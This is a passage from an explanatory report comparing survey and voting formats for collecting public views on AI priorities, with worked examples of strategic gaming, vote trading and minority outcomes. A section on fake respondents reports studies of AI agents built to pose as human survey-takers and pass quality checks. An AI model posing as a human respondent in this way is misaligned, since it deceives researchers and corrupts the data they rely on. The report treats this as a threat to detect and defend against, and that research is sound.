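In this study, unlike the one by Quarfoot and colleagues, noticeably more people dropped out of the quadratic survey (about 6%) than out of the rating scales (1% to 2%). Nothing the researchers knew about the respondents predicted who would leave. The researchers suspect a technical cause, since people had to move between two websites to complete the quadratic version.

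Neither this study nor the one by Quarfoot and colleagues compared quadratic voting with a constant-sum question. Cavaillé and colleagues say that future research could use a constant price to find out whether the benefit comes from the rising price or from making people consider all the issues together. If considering the issues together explains the benefit, a developer could get the same benefit by asking people to divide 100 points, which is easier to explain.

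Evidence on test-retest reliability is also missing. Cavaillé and colleagues asked people the same ten questions in the same format again after four months, but their article doesn't report how closely each person's two sets of answers agreed. One group in Quarfoot and colleagues' study used both formats, but completed the quadratic survey only once, so its answers don't provide this evidence either.

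### Mental effort and interfaces

Quadratic ballots can be long. Cheng and colleagues mention one in Colorado's House of Representatives with 107 bills and another at a Taiwanese government hackathon with 136 proposals. To find out how people cope with longer lists, they invited 41 people to a lab and analyzed the results from 40. Each participant voted on either 6 or 24 social issues. Half used an ordinary list. The others first sorted the issues into ones they leaned toward, leaned against or felt neutral about, then voted on the sorted list.

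Afterward, participants rated their workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The medians were:

| Interface | 6 issues | 24 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 39 | 34 |
| Sorting first | 30 | 43 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with ten people in each group. The researchers expected longer lists to be more demanding and sorting to help, but neither pattern appeared consistently. People facing 24 issues may settle for a rough answer, so a low workload isn't necessarily a good sign. With the sorting step, people spent more time on each issue and jumped around the list less, which suggests they were thinking harder about their priorities.

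In interviews, 39 of the 40 participants mentioned the effort of working out their preferences. Choosing the exact number of votes took mental effort for 18 of the 20 people with the ordinary list, but for only 12 of the 20 who sorted first. Eleven of those who sorted first felt good about their final answers, compared with six of those with the ordinary list. A developer with a long list could reasonably add a sorting step, but shouldn't expect it to make the survey feel easier.

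An interface for dividing points may not work as well for quadratic voting. When people divide points, taking one from an item always frees exactly enough to add one to another, but removing a quadratic vote may not free exactly enough to add one elsewhere. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, Wellings and colleagues (2023) compared ways of showing people how many tokens they had left. They tested these only on cumulative voting, a form of constant-sum, though they expected the findings to apply to quadratic voting with some extra explanation.

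### Two experiments on AI behavior

Researchers supported by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program have used quadratic voting to ask people how AI models should change. On their platform, Inclusive.AI, participants discuss a case with a chatbot and with one another, then spend tokens on four proposed changes. The researchers ran two experiments comparing quadratic voting with weighted voting. In quadratic voting, an option receives votes equal to the square root of the tokens a person spends on it. In weighted voting, each token counts as one vote, so the format is close to a constant-sum question.

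Both articles sometimes call the weighted condition "ranked", although they describe participants dividing tokens among the options, not putting the options in order. Someone who saw only the tables could easily conclude that the experiments compared quadratic voting with a ranking.

The researchers also varied how they distributed the tokens. In some groups, everyone had the same number. In others, a fifth of the participants held four-fifths of the tokens, 16 times as many each as the rest. With weighted voting, this fifth controls 80% of the votes. With quadratic voting, 16 times the tokens buy only four times the votes, so they control half if everyone splits their tokens the same way. A public survey would normally give everyone the same budget, so the equal groups are the most relevant.

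In the first experiment, Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, asked 114 US residents how a model should interpret political videos. The participants saw its interpretation of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate before discussing possible improvements. In the groups with equal tokens, the average allocations were:

| Proposed change | Quadratic voting | Weighted voting |
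|---|---|---|
| Provide more specific facts | 43% | 39% |
| Analyze the speakers' emotions | 26% | 29% |
| Add a way for users to give feedback | 15% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% |

The published shares for quadratic voting add up to only 92%, and the article doesn't explain why. The options finished in the same order in these two groups and in the two groups with unequal tokens. The 4-percentage-point difference for specific facts is about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

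Participants who used quadratic voting trusted the process more and worried less about unexpected results (an estimated difference of 0.48 points on a five-point scale, p = 0.013). The article reports significance tests of the voting method's effect only on what people thought of the process, not on how they spent their tokens, although its abstract says that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes".

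Under the best quadratic strategy, people allocate tokens in proportion to the squares of their weights, so they would concentrate their tokens more than people dividing points. This pattern did not appear consistently. The most popular option's average share was 4 percentage points higher with quadratic voting when tokens were equal, but 8 percentage points lower when they were unequal. Participants may have divided their tokens as they would have divided points, in which case taking square roots would understate the strength of their preferences.

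The second experiment was about gender stereotypes in images. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, recruited 177 people through personal contacts, Facebook and direct messages. The first round included 102 people from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and the second included 75 blind people in the United States. Participants discussed an image that OpenAI's DALL·E generated for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They then voted on whether to keep the model as it was, use more information about the user, track and apply users' preferences, or add specific flags and tags to requests.

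The voting method was associated with how people allocated their tokens in the first round (p ≈ 0.02), but not in the second (p ≈ 0.37). In the first round, people who used quadratic voting gave 11 percentage points less to the option of using more information about the user. The evidence for this effect weakened (p = 0.107) when the statistical model also allowed it to depend on how the tokens were distributed. When tokens were distributed equally, tracking users' preferences had the largest average share under both methods in the first round, and adding flags and tags did in the second.

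Participants considered quadratic voting fairer than weighted voting, by an estimated 0.39 points (p = 0.037), but rated it lower for participatory democracy and civil liberties. One person praised the quadratic vote because "It treated everyone equally and no one had special influence", but this applies just as well to weighted voting, which also gives everyone an equal budget. A process that feels fair is valuable to a company that few people trust, but perceived fairness doesn't show that the results represent people's priorities more accurately.

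The article also says that quadratic voting gave marginalized people significantly more influence than one-person-one-vote would have. The experiment can't support this, because none of the groups used one-person-one-vote. People from the Global South and blind Americans also voted in separate rounds, without a larger group voting against them, so the results don't show how either group would fare as a minority.

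## How each format can be gamed

People who consider a vote fair may still gain by answering insincerely. A respondent who wants privacy to get 45% of a budget might give it all 100 points to pull a lower average closer to 45%. Respondents can also coordinate their answers, and one person can take part under several names. These threats need different remedies. A well-designed aggregation rule can remove the reward for exaggerating, but it would still count ballots from fake respondents.

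The surveys that AI developers have run so far gave people little reason to strategize. If one person in a sample of 1,000 raises privacy from 45 points to 100, the average for privacy goes up by 0.055 points. Strategizing also makes sense only if the person believes the developer will act on the result, and in its response to the 2023 survey on AI risks, OpenAI didn't name any change it would make to a model because of the answers. Doubt that the developer will act also gives people less reason to think carefully about their answers. If surveys start to set budgets or rules, the incentive to strategize will grow, especially for companies and campaign groups that can organize many respondents.

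### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that use people's rankings to pick one winner without chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, then either one person's ballot always decides the result or somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues note this result in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

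Formats that use points or credits can also be gamed. Allan Gibbard's proof covers every kind of ballot, including those on which people write numbers. If there are three or more possible results and no single person decides the outcome, no ballot can guarantee each person an answer that is best for them whatever everyone else does. A more detailed ballot lets people report more of what they care about, but it also gives them more ways to exaggerate.

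The theorem doesn't show how often lying helps or how much a liar gains. One way around it is to use chance, as in the "random dictatorship" that Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. A developer could draw one ballot at random and adopt that person's ideal budget. Nobody would gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if the developer draws it. Over many draws, the budgets in the running example would average out to the honest constant-sum result. But a developer sets a budget only once, so it would run a 10% risk of giving 70% of the money to minority-language support.

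A survey can also get around the theorem if people's preferences follow a certain pattern. Suppose it asks only what percentage of a budget should go to preventing misuse, and everyone prefers results nearer the percentage they actually want. Using the median answer as the result then removes any reason to lie. Someone who wants more than the median can't raise it by exaggerating, and answering below it could only lower it.

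### Exaggerating with points

Averages have no such protection, and a person in a small group can misreport their preferences to get exactly the result they want. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (De Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two people divide a budget between two items. One wants a 100–0 split and the other wants 50–50, so their honest answers average to 75–25. If the second person reports 0–100 instead, the average becomes the 50–50 split they wanted.

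In the running example, suppose the 30 people who care most about privacy put all their points on it. The table shows the effect under several rules, including a truthful rule explained in the next subsection.

| Rule and behavior | Accuracy | Misuse prevention | Privacy | Minority-language support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 34.5 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 11.5 |
| Average, the 30 exaggerate | 25.5 | 21.5 | 43 | 10 |
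| Average, everyone gives 100 to their favorite | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Median, whether or not the 30 exaggerate | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Truthful rule, whether or not the 30 exaggerate | 38.6 | 35 | 20 | 6.4 |

Exaggeration brings privacy close to the 45 points that the 30 people want. The gaps between the result and their ideal budget add up to 13 points, down from 37.

If everyone gives all their points to their favorite item, the constant-sum ballot works like a vote for a single item, and misuse prevention gets nothing. The largest group would regret that result, because its members want 35 points for misuse prevention. If 33 of them instead put everything on accuracy and 27 put everything on misuse prevention, the result is 33 points for accuracy, 27 for misuse prevention, and 30 and 10 for the other two items. Nobody can then get closer to their ideal by changing only their own ballot,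 and the result is close to the honest average. Exaggeration therefore does more damage when only one group does it, or when people exaggerate without knowing what others will do.

The median stops the 30 people from gaining anything, but it also leaves 40 of the 100 people with no influence on the result. The other 60 gave identical answers, so the medians match that group's ideal budget whatever numbers the 40 put on their ballots.

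### Truthful ways to divide a budget

The medians in the example add up to 100 only because one group has a majority. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives a case where the medians add up to more. Three people each split a budget of 100 equally between two of three projects, and each leaves out a different project. Every project then has answers of 50, 50 and 0, so every median is 50 and the total is 150.

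Rescaling the medians to add up to 100 fixes the total but gives people a new reason to lie. In another of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, five people's answers have medians of 10, 10 and 60. These add up to 80, so rescaling turns them into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One of the five wants 20, 20 and 60. By reporting 35, 35 and 30, this person lowers the third median to 30 and leaves the other two unchanged. The medians now add up to 50, so rescaling doubles them to the 20, 20 and 60 this person wants.

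*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) presents a fix that gives respondents no incentive to misstate their priorities. For each item, the method adds one more imaginary answer than there are respondents, then takes the median of the real and imaginary answers together. The imaginary answers start at zero and rise on a fixed schedule until the medians add up to 100.

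For example, three people report budgets of 0, 50, 50; 50, 50, 0; and 90, 0, 10. The ordinary medians are 50, 50 and 10, a total of 110. In the version that Freeman and colleagues call independent markets, the imaginary answers stay evenly spaced as they rise. When they reach 0, 20, 40 and 60, the medians are 40, 40 and 20, and the process stops because these total 100.

With the imaginary answers held fixed, a false answer can only move the medians away from what the liar wants. The imaginary answers then move to restore the total, which may help the liar, but never by more than the first change hurt. In the running example, independent markets produces the last row of the table, and the 30 people gain nothing by exaggerating.

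This honesty has several drawbacks. Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if it splits the money by headcount when each person wants all of it to go to one item. Independent markets is proportional, but it can produce a budget that could be changed to suit some people better and nobody worse. Only one rule in the family always avoids that waste, and it heavily favors majorities. If 100 people want everything spent on one item and 99 want everything spent on another, the first item gets all the money. De Berg and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that no truthful rule of any kind can be both proportional and free of this waste.

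Truthful rules can also give results far from the honest average. De Berg and colleagues considered rules that treat all people alike and all items alike, and whose results never jump after a tiny change in the ballots. On the worst-case ballots for four items, every truthful rule of this type puts some item 37.5 points away from its average. In the running example, independent markets differ from the honest average by at most 7.5 points, for misuse prevention.

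The main doubt about using this rule in a survey about AI is whether its guarantee that no one can gain by lying holds for real people. The guarantee assumes that each person judges a budget by adding up how far each item is from their ideal amount. Amster and colleagues found that few of their respondents consistently treated equal gaps on different issues as equally bad. Someone who minds a cut to privacy more than an equal cut to accuracy could still gain by lying. The rule would also be hard for a developer to explain, unlike an average, which anyone can check.

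### Burying a rival item

In best-worst scaling, people can help a favorite by ranking its closest rival lower than they really would, though they can't pile points on the favorite itself. In the example, privacy takes second place with a score of 0.07, ahead of misuse prevention at 0. The largest group prefers misuse prevention to privacy. If its 60 members pretend that privacy is their lowest priority, below minority-language support, privacy's score falls to −0.33 and misuse prevention takes second place. Each member has to change only two of eight picks.

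The same lie works when a developer ranks items by average win rate. Each of the 60 has to give only one false answer, choosing minority-language support over privacy when they see that pair. Privacy's average win rate then drops from 53% to 33%, below misuse prevention, which stays at 50%.

Burying can backfire if the other side does it too. Suppose the 30 people who put privacy first respond by pretending misuse prevention is their lowest priority. The best-worst scores become 0.73 for accuracy, −0.20 for misuse prevention, −0.20 for minority-language support and −0.33 for privacy. Minority-language support, which 90 of the 100 people consider least important, now beats privacy and ties with misuse prevention.

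Asking only for the most important item in each set would not remove the motive to lie. With honest answers, privacy would get 90 picks and misuse prevention 60. If the largest group picked misuse prevention instead of accuracy in the set that also contains privacy, misuse prevention would rise to 120 picks and take second place, while accuracy would still finish first with 160. Counting head-to-head majorities would remove the motive in this example, because misuse prevention already beats privacy 60 to 40, but the theorem rules out a general protection against lying.

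Adding items can have the same effect as lying about them. If someone adds "prevent minor misuse" to the list and everyone ranks it just below misuse prevention, misuse prevention gains an opponent it always beats, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. Privacy's falls from 53% to 50% because 60 people prefer the new item to it. The two original items swap places even though everyone answered honestly. In a wiki survey, where respondents can submit items, a campaign group could try this deliberately. Moderators can prevent it by rejecting near-duplicates, as they did in the 2023 survey on AI risks.

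### Splitting and trading quadratic votes

Quadratic voting limits what people gain from simple exaggeration. If the 30 privacy supporters spend all their credits on privacy, each gets 10 votes for it instead of 7.8, but gives up about 5.2 votes for accuracy and 3.5 for misuse prevention. Privacy's share of all votes rises from 27% to 35%, whereas under constant-sum it rises from 26.5 to 43 points. If the vote shares set a budget, the 30 people are still better off exaggerating.

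A person can also gain votes in quadratic voting by splitting credits among several accounts, because each additional vote for an item takes more credits than the last. One account with 100 credits can cast ten votes for an item, while four accounts with 25 credits each can cast five apiece, or 20 in total. If the survey gives every account 100 credits, the four accounts can cast 40 votes. Four accounts with full budgets would also quadruple a person's influence in a constant-sum survey.

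Real people can exploit the same weakness by trading votes. Suppose one person cares only about privacy and another only about minority-language support. Voting alone, each spends 100 credits to cast ten votes for their own item. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two items, each casts about 7.1 votes per item, and both items get about 14.1. Ten people with ten different favorites could raise each one from 10 votes to 31.6 in the same way. Trading gains nothing with constant-sum, where two allocations of 50 points count the same as one of 100.

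This sort of trade needs trust, because if the second person breaks the agreement and spends everything on minority-language support, that item gets 17.1 votes and privacy only 7.1. The danger is therefore greatest among people who know each other or can check how their partners voted.

### How often people exploit the rules

Puppe and Rollmann tested averages and rescaled medians in a laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany. They assigned each of 120 participants, mostly students, an ideal split of 100 units among three projects. Participants voted in groups of five, half of which used averages and half rescaled medians. Each participant earned more money the closer the group's result came to their assigned split.

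When votes were averaged, only about 6% were sincere. When participants didn't know what the others wanted, the share of sincere votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of votes exactly matched the strategy that theory predicts, which often meant putting everything on one project. Participants did worse when the best strategy was to give everything to a project other than the one they most wanted to fund.

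With rescaled medians, 19% of votes were sincere, although sincere voting was a good strategy in 18 of the 20 roles. Most insincere votes did not successfully manipulate the result. Participants whose answers were far from the median could often change them without affecting the result, and some said they had tried to irritate the others. In the remaining two roles, a participant could have obtained their ideal budget by exploiting the rescaling, but nobody worked out how. Groups that used medians also earned more on average. So a rule that people can exploit in theory may still work well if it is hard to work out how.

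These participants had money at stake, a fifth of the votes in their group and several rounds of practice. Someone answering a public survey about AI usually has none of these. The experiment shows what people can learn to do when the result matters to them, but not how many do it in real surveys, where researchers can't check answers against respondents' true priorities.

### Strategic feedback in model training

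People who compare a model's answers can also misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied training methods designed for raters who disagree, and proved that one insincere rater can almost completely ruin the result of one such method. In their example, this rater strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. Because there is no honest feedback about that feature to offset it, the rater's false feedback steers the model.

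They also proved that preventing such lies entirely can greatly reduce the benefit to raters. With k raters, any method that never rewards lying produces, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the benefit that the best model would give them, or a thousandth for 1,000 raters. The bound describes extreme disagreements, so it doesn't predict what would happen with ordinary raters.

The proposed compromise estimates each rater's values separately, takes the median across raters for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. Under certain conditions, raters have little to gain by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. However, each person must make enough varied comparisons for the method to estimate their values, which is a lot to ask of a member of the public.

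Wojtowicz and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by assuming more about people's preferences, namely that each person's view of an answer is a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, nobody gains by lying if the developer holds a separate vote on each question the model will receive. The same is true of ordinary training on pooled comparisons, provided people answer without error and the training questions match those the model receives in use. People can't exaggerate in a single comparison because they can only choose one of the two answers.

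People make errors, which makes exaggeration possible again. Someone who slightly prefers one answer might honestly choose it 60% of the time over several similar questions. If they choose it every time instead, their mild preference looks strong, because the usual models estimate strength from consistency. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers to controversial questions do waver, so this kind of exaggeration is probably possible in practice.

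Voting on each question also ignores how much people care, so a majority with a mild preference can override a minority with a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in extreme cases, a random dictatorship loses almost all the possible benefit for this reason. The losses were limited in four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's comparisons of AI answers.

### Fake and AI-generated respondents

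Most fake respondents in paid surveys probably want the payment and don't care about the result, but their answers still distort it. If 16% of respondents in the example were bots that answered at random, averaging 25 points for each item, the average for accuracy would fall from 34.5 to 33 points and the average for minority-language support would rise from 11.5 to 13.7.

A few fakes can do more damage if they all back the same item. Suppose a campaigner adds five fake respondents to the 100 real ones, and all five back only minority-language support. The item's constant-sum average rises from 11.5 to 15.7 points, and its share of quadratic votes rises from 10.3% to 12.8%. Its constant-sum median stays at 5 points because 90 of the 100 real respondents gave it exactly 5.

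AI has made convincing fake survey responses easier to produce. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered coherently and passed a wide range of quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a managed panel, where companies track each member's devices and behavior over time. Two of the five researchers had worked for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, but their distinction is sound. Completing one open-link survey doesn't show that an agent could keep up a false identity for months.

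The best estimates suggest that AI-generated answers are still rare on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded 2026 study of surveys run through 13 companies. At 12 of them, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older, simpler bots. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outside researchers test its detection tool.

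Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched people's donated ChatGPT histories with their survey records instead of using detection tools. AI had helped with only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and there was no detectable increase in more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used AI at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The study could have missed people who used other chatbots, and those with the most to hide may not have shared their histories. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, gives a much higher figure, almost one-third, but it covers reported AI use in crowd work that involves a lot of writing.

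Guntuku also found that workers were almost certain to be paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when the instructions banned AI. Half of these submissions involved closed-ended questions, but the platform's AI detector checked only open-ended text. All four formats for weighing priorities use closed-ended questions.

Low rates may not last either. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) found that free software and downloadable models could complete a survey on a personal computer for little more than the cost of electricity. No single check caught every agent tested. Written answers identified the agents more clearly than timing or ratings did, so a developer should add at least one open-ended question to a ballot that otherwise collects only clicks and numbers.

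Asking respondents whether they are AI catches some agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that agents often identified themselves and declined to answer surveys meant for humans. Rilla and colleagues' agents rarely admitted being AI, but the researchers had instructed them to pose as people, as a fraudster would. The question is easy enough to include, but it won't stop anyone who is trying to cheat.

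### Defenses

The most useful defense is to choose respondents at random instead of letting them volunteer. An organization with 100,000 members includes about one in 2,600 American adults, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include no more than one of them. On a public website like the one New York used for its wiki survey, the same organization could easily outnumber everyone else. Random selection also makes coordination harder, because allies are unlikely to be in the sample together. But it doesn't prevent an invited person from exaggerating or letting an AI answer for them.

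Identity checks limit each person to one ballot. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood argues that the technology to verify human participation already exists. But checks can exclude real people. In the Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three ways of removing fake respondents from a survey of 11,114 American adults. Matching names to voter records increased error because it removed valid respondents. Trap questions almost eliminated the habit of agreeing with everything, but no single method reliably solved the problem. The survey dates from November 2024, and trap questions are probably less effective against current AI agents.

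Quadratic voting needs both identity checks and secret ballots. *Plural Voting*, a guide from RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, recommends verification to prevent duplicate voting and privacy to prevent vote buying. If people can't prove how they voted, someone who agreed to trade votes can break the agreement without getting caught, and a vote buyer can't check whether they got the votes they paid for. Letting people change their answers until the survey closes also makes a screenshot poor proof of their final vote.

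Keeping ballots secret can conflict with keeping the process open. Democratic legislators in Colorado used anonymous quadratic ballots to rank spending bills until a court ruled in January 2024 that anonymous voting conflicted with the state's open-meetings laws, according to Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting* (2026). Because a company's public survey is not a legislative meeting, the developer could keep names secret and publish the ballots for others to recount. But if the list of items is long, a vote buyer could ask a voter for an unusual pattern of small votes and then look for it in the published ballots.

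Randomly assigning items makes best-worst scaling and pairwise comparison harder to game. New York's survey had 269 ideas, and people answered 22 pairs on average. If the pairs were random, someone who answered that many would have about a one in six chance of seeing any particular idea. Someone determined to vote it up or down could keep voting until it appeared, so a developer should also limit how much one person's votes can count. Under Salganik and Levy's scoring method, someone who votes a thousand times still counts as one person, unless they can return under a new identity.

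## What each format does to small groups

Defenses against gaming limit how far a few people can move a result, and they can also shut out a small group with a real need. In the running example, taking the median of everyone's points stops five fake respondents from raising the result for minority-language support, but it also stops the ten real people who put that item first from raising it.

### Where a minority gets lost

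A survey may reach too few members of a small group. If 1% of the public speaks a certain language at home, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Offering the survey only in English is worse, because it excludes the people who most need support for other languages, however large the sample.

A format may also fail to record how much people care about an item. Suppose the ten people's weights were 28 for minority-language support, 27 for accuracy, 25 for privacy and 20 for misuse prevention. They would rank the items in the same order as before, but language support would matter only slightly more to them than accuracy. The table compares the results for language support in the two cases, assuming honest and consistent answers.

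| Format and rule | The ten give it 70 points | The ten give it 28 points |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one item | 10% | 10% |
| Best-worst score | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Pairwise win rate | 10% | 10% |
| Constant-sum, median | 5% | 5% |
| Constant-sum, average | 11.5% | 7.3% |
| Quadratic votes | 10.2% | 7.6% |

Best-worst scaling and pairwise comparison put language support last in both cases, with identical scores. Real respondents would waver between items they value almost equally, so a choice model could detect some of the difference. Ballots on which respondents allocate points or credits record it directly.

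The median row shows a third way a minority's priorities can disappear from the results. The ten people reported their 70 points, but the aggregation rule discarded that information. More respondents or a more detailed ballot would not fix this.

### Share, protection or total welfare

If the standard is a proportional share, 11.5% is exactly the right result for the ten people. The honest average is the budget that would result if each of the 100 people controlled 1% of the money and divided it as they liked. The ten people would put 7% of the total into language support, and the other 90 would add 4.5%.

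Protection from the majority may require more, perhaps 20% of the budget, which the developer would have to set aside before counting any ballots.

Under a total-welfare standard, the best option is the one with the largest sum of everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a language project would benefit each of the ten people by 70 points and harm each of the other 90 by 5 points. The gains of 700 exceed the losses of 450, so the project should go ahead. If it harmed each of the others by 8 points, the losses would be 720 and the project should not go ahead, even though the ten people would need it just as much. A developer's promise to maximize total welfare therefore doesn't guarantee a minority any particular outcome.

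These standards need separate measurements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a few statements to represent a large discussion. It measures welfare, proportional representation and agreement across political groups separately, because one very popular opinion can dominate a total of approvals.

### Why quadratic voting can weaken a concentrated minority

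Language support gets a smaller share of quadratic votes than of honest points, although quadratic voting has a reputation for helping minorities. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) proposed quadratic voting as an answer to the tyranny of the majority, arguing that older remedies such as supermajority rules and court-protected rights can cause gridlock or corruption.

The reputation comes from a comparison with majority voting. With one vote per person, the language project would lose 90 to 10. If each person instead spreads 100 credits over this and other issues according to their weights, the ten supporters cast about 97 votes for the project and the 90 opponents cast about 79 against, so it passes.

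The project would win by a wider margin with points, 700 to 450, than with quadratic voting, because quadratic prices penalize people who concentrate on one item. The ten people in the example make up 10% of the voters but cast only 8% of the quadratic votes. If each opponent's loss from the project were 7 points instead of 5, the project would still win on points, by 700 to 630, but would lose the quadratic vote by about 97 to 111.

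However, people may not allocate their points honestly when the result matters. The next table shows language support's share when different people put all their points on their favorite item.

| Who exaggerates | Constant-sum average | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Only the ten | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Only the other 90 | 7% | 9.3% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% |

If everyone exaggerates, the two formats give the same result, and the ten people get a share equal to their share of the population. Quadratic voting gives them a larger share when they are honest and others exaggerate, but about a percentage point less when everybody is honest. That seems a reasonable trade for a vote that sets a real budget, but a poor one for a survey in which people have little reason to exaggerate.

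### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez tested whether letting voters express how strongly they feel helps minorities without harming everyone else. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions being considered for the state ballot. The propositions would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools, made police check immigration status, lengthened the time before teachers could get tenure, and required a public vote on large infrastructure projects.

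Participants said how they would vote on the propositions and divided 100 points among them by importance. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of two voting methods. With storable votes, each person had one regular vote on every proposition and a bonus vote to add to any one of them. The other group used a simplified quadratic ballot, on which each person could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2 each, two with a weight of 1.5 each, or one with a weight of 2. To give the votes some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting any proposition that passed.

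Neither method changed any of the four results. But each sample provided only one set of results, so the researchers drew people at random from each sample to create 10,000 simulated electorates. They measured welfare by adding up the points of everyone on the winning side of each proposition. On their scale, 0% is the welfare expected from tossing a coin and 100% is the best possible. The figures below are averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes, including that they voted as they had in the survey.

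| Measure | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority victory in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

Under both quadratic voting and storable votes, minorities won fairly often and average welfare rose, although the welfare differences were not statistically significant. Quadratic voting looks riskier in the last row mainly because of chance differences between the samples. Majority voting already worked well in the quadratic sample, which left less room for a minority victory to improve welfare. In simulations that combined the samples, minorities won at least once in 34% of electorates with quadratic voting and 18% with storable votes. Welfare fell in about one in seven of those cases under either method.

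Some of the harmful victories came from people concentrating their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, though it was the best choice for only 24% given their points. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2019), an earlier version of the study, found that adding a regular vote on each proposition greatly reduced harmful minority victories and had little effect on average welfare. An AI developer could similarly give everyone one free vote per item before they spend their credits.

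Both methods also reduced inequality, measured by how often people got their way on the issues they cared about most. But a "minority" in this study means the smaller side on one proposition, which was sometimes nearly half the voters. Most minority victories were on immigration and bilingual education, and the sides on immigration were almost equal, at 136 to 130 in the quadratic group. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a group of 10% with its own priorities would fare. The Inclusive.AI experiments also provide little, because blind Americans and people from the Global South voted in separate rounds.

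Earlier work on storable votes was more encouraging for minorities with strong views. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, found that an especially intense minority had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and that these victories raised total welfare 85% to 95% of the time.

### Groups hidden in pooled comparisons

Developers usually pool the comparisons used to train a model without tracking who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of how this can harm a small group. A company trains a chatbot that helps students apply to college, and asks its users which answers they prefer. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to omit this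 information, which saves most users a little reading but could leave a few unable to afford college.

Collecting more comparisons would not solve this. Suppose 20 of every 100 users are low-income and the information is worth 10 units to each of them, while each of the other 80 users loses 1 unit by reading it. The total benefit of 200 exceeds the total loss of 80, so the chatbot should mention the grants. If the information were worth only 2 units to each low-income user, the benefit would be 40 and the chatbot should leave it out. Users would make the same choices in both cases, with 20 for the information and 80 against. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which option has the highest average value.

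They also prove that the standard method's Borda ranking matches average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. Options that meet a minority's special need break that condition. For example, opinions on Pell Grants vary far more than opinions on essay deadlines.

Switching to majority rule might not help small groups. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object to Borda scoring because it can overrule a majority. In their example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins with 7 Borda points to blue's 6, although most people prefer blue. Their alternative always picks an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and chooses at random when majority preferences form a cycle. In the running example, accuracy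 beats every other option, so the ten people would get nothing from a vote on the developer's single top priority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. They tried this on a dataset that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about avoiding harm, without telling the model which were which. In one version of their method, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated values for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harm data, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer can take a drop like this as a sign that a single score is hiding a disagreement, but it doesn't show who disagrees. In this test, the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not two social groups.

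### What two answers per person can recover

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) asked how much a developer can learn if each person answers only one or two comparisons. They assumed that a person's view of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and formality.

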